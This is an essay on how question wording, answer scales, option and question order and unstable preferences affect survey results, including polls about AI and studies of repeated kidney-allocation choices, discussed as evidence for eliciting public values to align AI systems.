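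The average gap between the two versions was 14.7 points in the original survey, 11.7 in the repeat with the same supplier, and 4.9 in the repeat with the better one. Low-quality respondents therefore account for perhaps two thirds of the original gap, and the rest is a real effect of wording. The link with education also disappeared in the better sample. In the weaker sample it persisted even among people who had passed every attention check, so these checks do not fully solve the problem. If acquiescence is symmetric, a gap of 4.9 points means that either wording alone is off by about 2.5 points. An error of that size would rarely reverse a majority, but it could change the order of proposals with similar support in an agree/disagree vote like the one behind *Collective Constitutional AI*.

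### Leading questions

A leading question gives a reason for one answer and not for the other. YouGov tested leading questions on whether the UK should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, a subject on which about a quarter of the public usually has no opinion. A third of the sample saw a statement in favour of leaving so that the country could better control its borders. Another third saw one in favour of remaining so that everyone's rights would have legal protection. The rest answered a neutral question.

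| Version | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: leave, for border control | 38% | 41% |
| Agree or disagree: remain, for human rights | 21% | 61% |
| Should the UK withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% |

The statement for leaving nearly doubled support for leaving, while the statement for remaining raised support for staying by 13 points and hardly changed support for leaving. Much of the movement came from people who took neither side, whose share fell from 32% on the neutral question to about 20% on both leading versions.

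YouGov attributes the differences to the reasons in the statements, but both leading versions also used an agree/disagree format and the neutral one did not. Some of the 18-point rise in support for leaving may therefore come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The versions also may not measure the same opinion, since a person could want to leave the Convention but reject the claim about borders.

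In a separate experiment, YouGov tried to isolate acquiescence. It asked whether people agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, and 22% did. Adding "or disagree" to the question made no real difference (24%). When the options were "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% chose "too little". YouGov attributes the drop of five to seven points to acquiescence. But the last version also listed two alternatives that the others had left unstated, which may itself have drawn some people away from "too little".

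Leading wording had much less effect on a question about AI. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in developing certain AI systems. YouGov asked a random third of 1,000 Americans only whether they supported such a pause, and 57% did. Support was 61% in a version that cited the leaders and their fears of "profound risks", and 60% in one that added the critics' case. With about 330 people per version, chance could produce gaps of about seven points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but not one as large as the 18 points on the Convention.

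YouGov had put the one-sided wording to a different sample earlier that month, and 69% had supported the pause. The two results for this wording differed by eight points, twice the largest difference between the wordings in the later test. The first poll was closer in time to the leaders' letter, and its question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence. Rethink Priorities later found 51% support with a version that mentioned only "some" technology leaders and gave the opposing view of others. In every one of these polls, at least twice as many people supported the pause as opposed it.

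Changing the name of the technology also made no difference in a GovAI survey of 2,000 Americans, whose *Appendix C* compares answers on whether society should manage "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" carefully. Results differed more between two polls that described AI differently. In early 2023, Monmouth University called it "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities, which didn't use that phrase, estimated 48%. But Rethink Priorities also polled later and offered more gradations of good and harm, and it says the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. Comparing the two polls can't isolate the effect of wording as a split-ballot experiment could.

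### Framing in politics and in moral dilemmas

Leading questions resemble what political scientists call framing, which is presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled 138 framing experiments. Frames had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behavior. The effects were also small when people saw competing frames, as they usually do in political life. Framing also affected support for AI in a national survey experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. People who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box".

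Frames like these supply different considerations, so people whose answers change with the frame aren't necessarily making a mistake. A stricter test describes the same outcomes once as gains and once as losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between the same programmes described as deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second.

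That 50-point gap is far from typical. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, collected 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in which researchers had described moral choices in positive or negative terms. They express the results as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{gain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{loss}}}{s}$$

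In experiments that gave each version to a different group, the average effect size was 0.50. For a yes/no question on which opinion is almost evenly split, this corresponds to a gap of about 20 percentage points between versions. The original disease problem produced a somewhat larger effect (0.55) than other scenarios (0.46). Neither whether lives were at stake nor whether the participants were students made a significant difference.

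The average is probably too high, because small studies with weak results were scarce and many published results were only just statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding 93 hypothetical missing studies to make the spread of results symmetrical. That lowered the estimate to 0.22, or about 9 points on an evenly split question. The correction assumes that missing studies caused all of the asymmetry, so 0.22 is best read as a cautious estimate.

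Critics dispute that even these versions are equivalent. A respondent might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, for instance, which would make the certain option better in one version than in the other. McDonald and colleagues reply that this has to be argued case by case and doesn't change the size of the effects. They are right about the size, but the objection matters a good deal for judging whether respondents were inconsistent or had simply read the sentence in an ordinary way.

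A 9-point gap between two groups shows only the net change in answers, so more than 9% of people may be affected by the wording. If 20% would switch in one direction and 11% in the other, the groups still differ by 9 points, although 31% of people would have changed their answer. Finding out how many people a frame affects requires asking the same people both versions, which few of the studies did. The philosopher Joshua May has argued, much like someone who reads a 9-point gap as meaning that 91% of people are immune, that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and those slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) contest his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*

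### Should an AI be forbidden or allowed?

A hypothetical survey could ask "Should an AI system be forbidden to contact a doctor without the user's consent?" or the same question with "allowed" in place of "forbidden". Applying the results of the forbid/allow experiments above to these questions is an inference, since those experiments covered speeches, marriages and other subjects unrelated to AI.

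More people will probably refuse to allow the contact than would forbid it, but the size of the gap is less certain. Going by the American results, it could be anything from nothing to about 20 points. The upper half of that range seems more likely for AI, because few people have settled views about what an assistant may do, and both indifference and moderate opinions widen the gap. The steady support for a pause in AI development is some evidence against this, but a pause is a single well-publicised proposal, and none of the polls on it varied the verb.

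If 40% would forbid the contact and 55% would not allow it, most people answer no to each question. A developer would conclude that the public accepts the contact if the survey asked about forbidding it, but rejects it if the survey asked about allowing it. The choice of verb can reverse the majority only when opinion is fairly evenly divided. In Rugg's experiment, a majority opposed the speeches under both wordings, and in 1989 only a minority opposed interracial marriage under either.

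## How answer scales and order change people's answers

After choosing a verb, a developer who asks whether an AI system should be allowed to contact a doctor must also choose which answers to list, whether to include a middle one and what to ask beforehand. Most of these choices change how many people give a particular answer (the level of support), and a few can also change which side has more support (the lead).

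### Five polls on AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the website Our World in Data, compares five surveys of US adults. All five surveys used probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of letting anyone sign up.

McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report answers to a Pew question about feelings. In the polls in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents weighed harm against good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers expectations for the next ten years. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes a poll by Ipsos.

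| Survey (2026) | Question | Answers on offer | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | more concerned, equally concerned and excited, more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Does AI do more harm or more good? | more harm, equal amounts, more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | What will AI's impact on the US be over ten years? | five points from very positive to very negative, with "equal" in the middle | 39% | 35% | 18% |
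| Quinnipiac University, March | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | more good, more harm | 55% | none | 34% |
| Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | degrees of good and bad | 57% | none | 42% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, by 15 to 43 percentage points. But the positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, and negative answers are a majority in only three of the five surveys. The surveys also differ in subject, date and method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the scale.

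### A middle answer

Gallup and Quinnipiac asked the most similar questions. If their samples held the same views and only Gallup's "equal amounts" option caused the difference in their results, the 52% who chose it would consist of 16 points from the "more harm" side, 25 from the "more good" side and 11 from people with no opinion. The option would have drawn about three quarters of the people who otherwise say "more good", but less than a third of those who say "more harm".

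That assumption is generous, since Quinnipiac asked by telephone about people's own lives and Gallup asked online about AI in general. Still, there is reason to expect a middle option to draw more people from the positive side than from the negative side. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned about AI and only 6% were very excited. Most of the positive views were lukewarm, and moving to the middle changes a lukewarm answer only slightly.

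In a split-ballot experiment from the 1970s, the middle answer drew more evenly from both sides. Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether divorce should be easier or more difficult to obtain. When they offered only those two answers, 29% said easier, 45% said more difficult and 22% volunteered that it should stay as it was. When they also offered the third answer, 40% chose it, 23% said easier and 33% said more difficult. Among people who took a side, the share in favour of easier divorce was almost the same (39% without the middle answer and 41% with it).

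An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters looks more like the divorce experiment. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite. When the same voters gave their general view of AI, 46% were negative, 26% were favourable and 28% were neither. Among those who took a side, 37% were positive on the first question and 36% on the second.

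Offering a middle answer reliably lowers the share of people who choose either side, but it may or may not change the balance between them. Negative views outnumber positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey and by about 1.4 to one in Ipsos's. A developer could rely on the finding that negative views are more common, but not on either ratio.

Middle answers are also hard to interpret. Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately, and 35% were at least somewhat excited while 80% were at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. In Pew's format, these people would probably give the same middle answer as those who feel little either way. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, researchers asked people who had chosen "neither agree nor disagree" what they meant. Most had no opinion and had apparently chosen the middle option to avoid admitting it.

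People don't always choose the middle answer. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that only a quarter of US adults chose "about the right pace" in September 2026, while 64% thought development was too fast and 8% thought it was too slow.

Polls with different formats also show different changes in opinion over time. Between 2025 and 2026, the negative share rose from 44% to 55% in Quinnipiac's poll and from 31% to 39% in Gallup's, but only from 50% to 52% in Pew's, with each pollster comparing its results with its own earlier survey. Being more concerned than excited is different from expecting more harm than good, so someone who was already concerned in 2025 could have come to expect harm since then without changing their answer to Pew.

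### A "don't know" answer

Most people who lack an opinion don't say so unless the survey invites them to. In 1974, Schuman and Presser asked whether Russia's leaders were basically trying to get along with America. In the standard version, 50% agreed, 35% disagreed and 15% said they didn't know. When the interviewer added that people without an opinion should just say so, 38% did, and more people still agreed (39%) than disagreed (23%).

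Survey researchers disagree about which version is better. The invitation removes noise if the extra 23% would otherwise have guessed, but it also lets people with a real but vague opinion avoid working it out. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues found in 2002 that the invitation did not clearly improve the quality of the remaining answers and may have hidden some real opinions.

In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked respondents whether the people leading AI development represent their interests. Respondents could say they didn't know enough to answer, and 46% did, including 69% of those who had said they knew hardly anything about AI. When Quinnipiac asked that same group whether AI would do more harm or good in their lives, without offering that option, only 17% gave no opinion and 61% expected more harm. Part of the difference must come from the subject, because it is easier to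 have a hunch about how AI will affect your life than about who runs AI companies.

These least-informed respondents made up 19% of the sample. Leaving them out would reduce the lead of "more harm" from 21 points to about 17, so in this case excluding uninformed opinions would not change the overall answer.

### The numbers printed on the scale

Many surveys ask for a rating on a numbered scale and label only its two ends. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". One randomly assigned group saw the scale numbered from 0 to 10, and the other saw it numbered from −5 to +5. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% placed themselves at or below the midpoint, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 scale. After conversion to the same units, the average ratings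 were 6.4 and 7.3, respectively.

The effect was just as strong in a follow-up where 101 students rated their parents, so a dislike of giving oneself a negative score probably doesn't explain it. Schwarz and colleagues think the numbers change what the label means, so that "not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0 and outright failure next to −5. To test this, they showed 22 other students a rating of health satisfaction that someone had supposedly given. Students who saw −4 on the scale from −5 to +5 guessed that the person had visited a doctor 2.2 times in the past month, compared with 1.0 for those who saw the equivalent rating, 1 on the scale from 0 to 10.

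Negative numbers on a rating scale can push ratings down as well as up, so researchers can't simply correct for them in one direction. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) analysed a 2015 experiment in which 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain rated the impact of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". Ratings were lower on a scale from −5 to +5 than on one from 0 to 10. On the question about the world as a whole, 82% chose a point below the middle of the −5 to +5 scale, compared with 71% on the 0 to 10 scale. The differences in average ratings were small by the usual standards (Cohen's $d$ of 0.2 to 0.3), but they appeared on all five questions.

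The two results are compatible if a minus sign makes it clearer that the lower half of the scale means something bad. People who don't consider themselves failures would then avoid that half, and people who think climate change is harmful would choose it. Bottoni and Aizpurua similarly suggest that negative numbers may prompt harsher judgements of a subject people already worry about. If so, scales that run below zero would probably produce more negative ratings of AI's effect on society, though nobody has tested this in the surveys discussed here. In both experiments, the numbers didn't change which side of the scale more people chose.

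### Open and closed questions

An open question lets people answer in their own words, while a closed one gives them a list of answers. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked which issue had mattered most to people's vote. When the question was open, 35% said the economy, compared with 58% when the economy was one of five listed issues. People given the list could also name another issue, but only 8% did, compared with 43% who named an issue outside the list when the question was open.

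A list reminds people of issues they might have forgotten and suggests what kind of answer the researcher wants. With an open question, people may not mention an issue even if they think it is important. So neither 35% nor 58% is the true share of voters who cared most about the economy. But the economy was well ahead of the other four listed issues in both versions.

Items missing from the list are undercounted the most, like the equality option in the Moral Machine. Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local AI data centre whether each of three reasons was part of their opposition. 72% said yes to electricity costs, 64% to water use and 41% to noise. These figures rank the three reasons, but a fourth that the poll didn't ask about could be more common than any of them.

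Rewording an answer option can change which option is most popular. In January 2002, Pew asked half a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 52% chose the war on terrorism while 33% chose domestic policy. The war on terrorism was part of foreign policy, yet more people chose it, presumably because the phrase reminded them of recent attacks and "foreign policy" did not.

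### Option order and satisficing

Survey researchers call readers' preference for early options a primacy effect and listeners' preference for late ones a recency effect. Krosnick explains both by satisficing, a term he took from the economist Herbert Simon. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, contrast it with optimising, in which a respondent takes all four steps of answering with care. People who satisfice weakly take every step but less thoroughly, while those who satisfice strongly skip recall and judgement and pick whatever looks reasonable. Satisficing is more likely when the question is harder and when the respondent is less able or less motivated.

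Suppose a survey lists four principles for an AI assistant, and a respondent finds all four acceptable. On a written form, the respondent starts at the top, finds a reason to like the first principle and stops there. If an interviewer reads the list over the telephone, the respondent has no time to think about the first principle before hearing the second. The fourth is the easiest to remember, so it gets the most thought. Satisficing theory also predicts that people who settle for an acceptable answer will often say "agree", choose the middle of a scale or say they don't know, since these answers take little effort.

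Telephone experiments broadly support the account. In 2007, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues pooled 548 Gallup experiments in which the order of two options varied. Most effects favoured the option people heard last, and effects were larger when the question was hard to follow.

Option-order effects are usually small. Ballot papers provide good evidence for written lists, because some places rotate the order of candidates' names. Miller and Krosnick studied 118 races in Ohio's 1992 elections and found order effects in about half of them. Candidates gained an average of 2.5 percentage points from being listed first instead of last. Voters know some of the candidates and have party labels in many races, so the effect could well be larger for lists of unfamiliar principles.

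Whether an effect of this size changes the lead depends on how close the result is. Quinnipiac's published question on harm and good puts "more harm than good" last, where telephone respondents would tend to favour it. If moving an option from first to last place adds $d$ points to its share and takes them from the other option, then putting "more harm" first would change its 21-point lead to

$$21 - 2d$$

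With an order effect of $d = 2.5$ points, the lead is still 16 points, and it would disappear only if $d$ were above 10. But in the same poll, people expected AI to do more harm than good in health care by only 45% to 43%, so an order effect of just over one point would reverse that lead.

### Question order

An earlier question can also change answers to a later one. In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, and varied which man came first. Of those asked about Clinton first, 50% called him honest, compared with 57% of those who had already answered about Gore. Gore's figures were 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when each man came first and three points when each came second. Survey researchers call this an assimilation effect, because the answers moved closer together.

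In a contrast effect, question order makes the answers to two related questions differ more. In 2003, Pew found that 37% of Americans favoured legal agreements giving same-sex couples the rights of married couples. When the question came straight after one about same-sex marriage, 45% did. Some people who had just opposed marriage may have seen the agreements as a moderate alternative. The order had no significant effect on answers about marriage itself, so one question can affect answers to another without the reverse being true.

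In a 1948 survey by Hyman and Sheatsley, question order determined whether a majority of Americans said the United States should let communist reporters from other countries come in and report the news. About 36% said yes when this question came first, but 73% said yes when it followed a question about whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, apparently because they felt bound to apply the same rule to both sides. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found 55% and 75%. Order still made a 20-point difference, but opinion had become favourable enough that a majority said yes either way.

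Satisficing doesn't explain the reporter experiment well, because noticing that the two questions are alike and trying to answer them consistently takes more thought than answering each on its own. Question order also affects experts. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers on moral dilemmas, including two in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one, the only way to save them is to push a man in front of the trolley. In the other, someone can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. Philosophers who read about pushing first were more likely to judge diverting the trolley as bad as pushing the man.

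In a 2012 study, philosophers showed order effects about as large as those of other academics and non-academics. The order of the dilemmas also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue, or among those told to pause and consider other versions of the case. A survey that presents a series of dilemmas and then asks what rule an AI system should follow could therefore get different answers depending on the order of the dilemmas.

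Question order may also have affected answers in the AI polls. In March, Quinnipiac's interviewers asked how excited and how concerned people were about AI, and how far they trusted its output, before asking about harm and good. Because Quinnipiac used only one order, nobody can tell whether the earlier questions made the answers about harm and good more negative.

### Changing what the question is about

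In the experiments above, changing the form of the scale mostly raised or lowered the results. In the AI polls, whether positive or negative views lead depends more on what people are judging. Ipsos found that 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, but when the same people judged its effect on themselves, 50% said good and 49% said bad. Annenberg asked about AI's impact in 13 areas across its two 2026 surveys. In 12 of them, more people expected a negative impact than a positive one, but for medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one.

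A narrower description of AI may have a similar effect. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. In July 2025, 48% said good and 28% said bad, but by December the split was 41% to 40%. In Pew's survey that year, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. Many people have used ChatGPT and found it useful, whereas "AI" in general also covers job losses and weapons. But Napolitan polled only registered voters and asked what is good for the country rather than how people feel, so the mention of ChatGPT may explain only part of the difference.

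## Whether people hold definite values for a survey to find

Calling a wording effect a distortion implies that people had an undistorted answer to give, but some researchers think that many people have none. If they are right, neither verb in Rugg's forbid/allow experiment, for example, came closer to those people's real opinion, and a developer has no correct wording to find.

### Three accounts of an answer

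On the fixed-attitude account, people hold a view before the survey begins and report it with some error. For a rating scale, this means

$$\text{answer} = \theta + b + e$$

where $\theta$ is the person's attitude, $b$ is the push from this particular wording, and $e$ is random error that averages out to zero over many repetitions. A wording effect is a bias, and a better question would have less of it. But an experiment with two wordings reveals only the difference between their biases. If one version averages 6 and the other 8, the true average could be 6, 7, 8 or something outside that range. (Hill and Roberts got a single figure for belief in political claims only by assuming that the two errors were equal and opposite.)

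Anyone who thinks people hold definite values has to explain why they so often change their survey answers. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe a US survey that put the same questions to the same people six months apart. On two typical questions, about government services and relations with Russia, only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. The political scientist Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many people have no meaningful attitude on such issues and choose almost at random to oblige the interviewer. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that attitudes are very stable and that vague questions cause the changes. Zaller and Feldman find this reply incomplete because Achen doesn't explain where so much error comes from. By the usual estimates, error makes up half or more of the variation in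 answers to a typical attitude question.

Zaller and Feldman theorize that most people hold reasons for both sides of an issue, which they call considerations. In their theory, recall works like sampling, so people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that happen to come to mind.

Suppose that 80% of someone's considerations favour letting an AI assistant contact a doctor. If a single consideration comes to mind, the person says yes 80% of the time. If three come to mind and the majority decides, the chance of a yes is

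$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.90$$

On this account, question wording changes how likely a person is to recall each consideration. "Report the user" is more likely to bring betrayal to mind than "alert a doctor" is. The person holds a mixture of reasons, not a stored yes or no that either wording could reveal, so their opinion has "a central tendency and a variance".

Zaller and Feldman tested this on 457 Americans in May 1987 and reinterviewed 360 of them in June. People answered three policy questions and described what came to mind. One teacher strongly favoured more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. In an earlier paper on the same survey, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), Zaller and Feldman report that about two thirds of people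 gave reasons on both sides of an issue over the two interviews.

Among people who explained their answers right after giving them, those whose reasons all supported the same side gave the same answer in both interviews 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. Those whose reasons were evenly split gave the same answer both times in 50% to 59% of cases, as the theory predicts, though there were only 25 such cases across the three issues. Conflict among the reasons someone gave in a single interview hardly predicted a change of answer, which suggests that people like the teacher often don't notice they are torn.

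The construction account goes further. On this view, people sometimes put a preference together on the spot from whatever cues are available. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) introduces the idea in *The Construction of Preference* with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Lichtenstein and Slovic, who edited a later book with the same title, also suggest that preferences are sometimes constructed this way.

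The main evidence comes from gambles. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players compared two bets:

- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24
- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5

Two bets, one safer and one a long shot, are each worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amount of money on offer, while choosing draws attention to the chances of winning. In a later study, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant meals instead of money.

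If choosing and pricing each create a preference, a format effect is only a difference between the answers the two methods give, not a distortion of a preference people already held.

### The same kidney decision, ten times over

A split-ballot experiment can't easily distinguish between these accounts, because each person answers only one version. Asking the same person repeatedly is more informative. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with the kind of choice between two kidney patients that Freedman and colleagues had used. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session.

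The outcome measure is response stability, which is how often a person gives their most frequent answer when the same item is repeated:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their most frequent answer}}{\text{times the person answered the item}}$$

Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses patient A eight times is 80% stable. If that person has an 80% chance of choosing A each time, a survey that asks once will record the other patient 20% of the time, and two such surveys will disagree $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of the time. The lowest possible stability score is 50%, but someone who chose by coin toss all ten times would score about 62% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

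The first study recruited 30 people and the second 82, but many dropped out. Boerstler and colleagues analysed the 19 and 52 who had answered at least half of the questions. In the second study, the repeated pairs included three clear cases. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only five, and A also had more dependents and had waited longer. Participants departed from their usual answer to the clear cases at most 1% of the time. For controversial cases, Boerstler and colleagues report that participants did so about 10% to 18% of the time on average across both studies, though their figures for individual pairs range from 10% to 14%.

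These changes are better explained by how closely matched the two patients were. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each attribute and used the weights to score the patients. The closer the two scores, the less stable the answers. Accidental clicks don't explain the changes, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste is also an unlikely cause, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 to 10 for usual answers).

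If people's answers vary more when the choice between patients is close, that is compatible with either a fixed attitude or a pool of considerations. With a fixed attitude, random error seldom changes the answer when someone strongly favors one patient. With a pool of considerations, people give the same answer whichever ones come to mind, as long as all of them favor the same patient. The view that people construct their preferences when asked needs the further assumption that in clear cases they construct the same preference every time.

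One of the controversial pairs also shows that a divided result doesn't mean individuals are undecided. Patient A would gain 10 years, had a dependent and had waited longer, while patient B would gain 20 years. Participants chose A 53% of the time, but stability was 86%, compared with the about 60% expected if everyone had chosen more or less at random. Most participants leaned clearly toward one patient, but they disagreed about which.

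Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction about 80% of the time, only slightly more often than models of two different people, which agreed about 74% of the time. Imperfect fitting explains part of the disagreement between models of the same person. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed a simple rule, models of the same simulated participant still agreed only 88% of the time. The gap between 80% and 88% could arise because people changed their rule, answered noisily under an unchanged rule, or followed a rule that was harder to learn than the simulated one.

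### Who changed their rule and who was noisy

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale to find out. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who completed at least three of five sessions and passed the attention checks. The patients now differed in up to eight attributes, and six pairs appeared twice in each session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. With six to ten answers per person, choosing at random would produce a rate of 34% to 38%, so on the pair with the least consistent answers, people departed from their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by guessing.

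An important limitation of both studies is that their percentages mix changes over time with reactions to a new layout. The researchers shuffled the repeated pairs so that participants wouldn't recognise them, swapping the patients between left and right and changing the order of the attributes. Repeating some screens unchanged would have separated the two effects. Time may play a part, because shuffling should matter as much after one day as after ten, but in the larger study, models of the same person agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

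Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and once by how much the models fitted to their sessions agreed. The models also showed how many attributes each person relied on.

| Participants | Answers | Fitted rule | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | more stable | more stable | began with a simple rule and relied more and more on the main attribute |
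| 49 | more stable | less stable | began with a more complicated rule and simplified it |
| 55 | less stable | more stable | kept weighing many attributes in much the same way |
| 153 | less stable | less stable | weighed the most attributes and kept changing their importance |

The 49 participants are the most likely to have changed their rule, and the 55 are the most likely to have applied a steady rule noisily. The 153 are harder to classify. Their weights moved a lot, but the measure adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow. Noisy answers would also make the fitted weights change even if the person's actual rule stayed the same. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that the 153 spent less time on each pair than the 55 did.

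It is also unclear from the choices alone whether simplifying a rule is an improvement. People may learn over many choices what matters most to them, which would make their later answers the better guide to their values. Or they may get tired and look at only one line of the screen, in which case their earlier answers would be better.

Instability also made the answers harder to learn from. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on 80% of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. For one type of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 doubly unstable participants than for the 147 doubly stable ones. The gap was five points when they trained the language model GPT-2 on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 made more errors for every group. When the researchers trained a network on a single session, its predictions for the unstable group got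 worse over later questions in three of four tests.

Some of that extra error is unavoidable because the test answers are as noisy as the training answers. Even a network that had perfectly learned a person's usual choice would be "wrong" whenever the person departed from it. Higher error therefore doesn't prove that the network learned the wrong values. The growing error over time is better evidence of a problem, since noise alone would not cause more error in later sessions.

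### The argument from inconsistency

Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking put the options in a different order. Applied to alignment, the worry can be set out as an argument:

1. The same people give different answers to equivalent questions.
2. Someone who held a definite value would give the same answer to equivalent questions.
3. So people don't hold definite values on these matters.
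4. Developers can align an AI system only with definite values.
5. So on these matters there is nothing to align it with.

Most wording experiments show only the net difference between two groups, not how many people contradict themselves. Critics can also deny that the two wordings are equivalent. The kidney studies avoid both problems because the same person judged the same two patients more than once, and being on the left of the screen is no reason to receive a kidney. In these studies, people sometimes contradicted themselves on hard cases but almost never on clear ones.

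Even if people have no definite values about hard cases, their stable answers to clear cases still rule out many policies. For example, a system that gave kidneys to the patients who would gain the least from them, other things being equal, would contradict nearly everyone nearly every time. But clear cases mostly show which attributes count in a patient's favour. They don't show how many extra years of life outweigh having a dependent child, and a developer needs a survey mainly for trade-offs like that. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, hard cases reveal the most about a person's rule, and answers to them are the least stable.

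A preference can be stable within one question format and still depend on that format, so its stability also has to be tested across different wordings and response options. The kidney studies varied the layout but never the wording or the response format, and participants could not choose a lottery. In the Moral Machine dispute, the preference for saving women disappeared once people could ask the car to ignore gender. Only some of the answers that people repeat are therefore usable as alignment targets.

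### Can a definite value produce inconsistent answers?

On the fixed-attitude account, people can hold definite values and still answer inconsistently, just as two thermometers can give different readings for a patient who has one temperature. This is a fair reply as long as there is independent reason to believe the values exist. The kidney studies provide such a reason for many participants, who, on pairs that divided the sample, made the same choice about 86% of the time when they saw the pair again.

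The account works less well for the casino bets. Random error can't explain why nearly all the inconsistent players reversed in the same direction, so the account requires at least one method to be biased. In a 1990 experiment on the source of the bias, almost two thirds of the reversals occurred because people had overpriced the long shot. When offered a choice between the bet and the price they had named for it, they preferred the money. Slovic warns that this shows only that the two methods disagree. It doesn't show that choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it, because someone who took prices as the standard could call the choices biased.

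The sampling account conflicts with the same premise for a different reason. A person whose considerations are 80% in favour has a definite balance of considerations but will still sometimes answer no. Answers can also vary because a person is indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equally good claims can choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without changing their mind, and a forced choice will record this as inconsistency. A survey could test for indifference by giving patient A one more year of life. An indifferent person should then choose A every time, while a person torn between competing reasons may well keep wavering.

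Even the construction account supports the argument only on a strong reading. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, point out that "constructed" has more than one meaning. If it means that preferences change with context, all preferences are constructed, because context affects nearly every part of a choice. People can still hold definite values in that sense, just as someone who wants an umbrella only when it rains has a definite preference about umbrellas. The argument holds only if answers change with things the person would call irrelevant, such as which side of the screen an option appears on. Answers do sometimes change in that way, but the evidence falls well short of showing that they always do.

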